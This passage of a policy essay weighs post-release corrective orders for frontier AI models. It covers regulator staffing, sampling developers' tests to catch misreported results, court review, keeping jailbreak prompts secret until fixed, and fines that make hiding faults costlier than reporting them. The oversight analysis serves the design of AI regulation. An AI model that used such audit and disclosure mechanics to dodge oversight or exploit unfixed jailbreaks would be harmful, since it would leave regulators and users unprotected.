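A regulator may not have enough experts to write or check such an order. OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act would both let a developer release its model if the government missed its review deadline. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's version would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep pace with their releases.

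A regulator needs fewer people to issue corrective directives than to review every release, because it works only on faults that come to light, but it needs those people within days. OpenAI suggests letting CAISI offer competitive pay and temporary posts for researchers from industry, and giving it the flexible hiring powers the government used for its semiconductor subsidy programme. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. These are good reasons to build a public laboratory, at least for the test that decides whether a fault has been fixed.

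Even a well-staffed regulator would depend on the developer's evidence. The FAA depends on manufacturers in the same way and lets their employees make many findings on its behalf. This gives the agency access to expertise it could never hire, but it also contributed to the failure to question Boeing's assumptions about pilots before the 737 MAX accidents. Congress responded in 2020 by barring the FAA from delegating certain findings on critical systems until it had checked their assumptions about human behaviour.

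The invented order divides the work in a similar way. The developer runs the regression tests, because there are many of them and they need its computers, and the laboratory runs the test for the fault. The regulator should also repeat a random sample of the developer's tests. If the developer had misreported 5% of its results, a sample of 100 would include at least one misreported result 99% of the time. Sampling would not reveal a test that the developer had left out, so the regulator also needs to see the full list of tests and to have penalties for false statements, which Anthropic's framework includes.

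### Political misuse and secrecy

A government could use corrective orders to punish a company it dislikes. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before it forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The withdrawal may have been unrelated to the earlier dispute, but outsiders could not tell without published evidence.

The best protection is to apply the same test to everyone. In the hypothetical case, the laboratory would also run its 10,000 tasks on rival models that manage files, and any model above the limit would get the same order. Anthropic's framework also requires consistent treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. Publishing the findings and setting deadlines for renewal would make a weak order harder to keep in place.

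Courts provide another check. Anthropic's bill requires a judge's order before any suspension, while California's plan lets officials act first. When a judge should review an order probably depends on how much it restricts. A regulator should be able to impose a limited, reversible restriction like the recoverable store immediately, with a court challenge afterwards. An order withdrawing a whole model does much more damage if the regulator is wrong, so it should lapse within days unless a judge approves it. Anthropic's framework includes a similar option for imminent dangers.

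Some critics suspect the companies' motives instead. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) that Amodei's plan smelled of "a market leader that wants to freeze the market". Requiring approval before release could have that effect, because it delays newcomers who have no revenue yet. Orders after release are less likely to do so, since a company pays for a fix only if its model has a fault. Anthropic's plan also exempts developers below certain levels of computing and revenue or research spending. This protects small companies, but the agency could not order fixes to a small developer's model even if it were widely used. A corrective power should therefore depend on the danger and the number of users instead.

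Publishing the evidence can be dangerous. The FAA can describe a cracked part in detail because nobody can use the description to crack more parts, but a full account of a jailbreak helps attackers. For such faults, the regulator could publish the affected versions, the type of harm, the failure rate and the required result, and give the exact prompts only to the developer, the laboratory and any court that hears a challenge. It could release the prompts once the fix was in place.

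The White House goes much further and keeps its whole framework for evaluating frontier models private. Semafor's *View* notes that governments don't use secret tests for car safety, although it argues that officials may not have much of a method to hide yet. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, warns that classified testing is more likely to become a licensing system in practice. A secret pass mark would be especially harmful for corrective orders, because developers would not know what standard they had to meet and customers could not tell whether the developers had met it.

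### Users who lose out, and developers who stay silent

A corrective order can also hurt people who were using the model safely. Under the invented order, a company that deletes customers' personal data on request might break privacy law, because the file tool would keep the data for another 90 days. The directive should let such a company apply for an exemption, perhaps with an employee carrying out those deletions. The FAA's rules on alternative methods and special flights serve the same purpose. The regulator should also estimate how much useful work each order would prevent, as the FAA estimates the cost of parts and labour, and keep an unaffected earlier version of the model available where one exists.

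Developers who fear orders may be less willing to report faults. Australia will have to deal with this problem when it writes the mandatory incident reporting rules it announced in November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not address limits on how the government may use the reported information. A separate official review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

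Those protections should let a developer that promptly reports a fault escape penalties, but not the directive to fix it. Hiding a fault then has to cost more, on average, than fixing it. Suppose an order would cost a developer $10 million and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of discovering a hidden fault. If discovery brings both the order and a fine, hiding the fault is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $30 million. If direct reports from customers, researchers and employees raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

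The law also has to define what developers must report. Khan cites the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022; four years later, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. A corrective system could start with a narrower rule than "critical incident", requiring developers to report any reproducible fault in a deployed model that has caused serious harm or that their own staff have judged capable of causing it.
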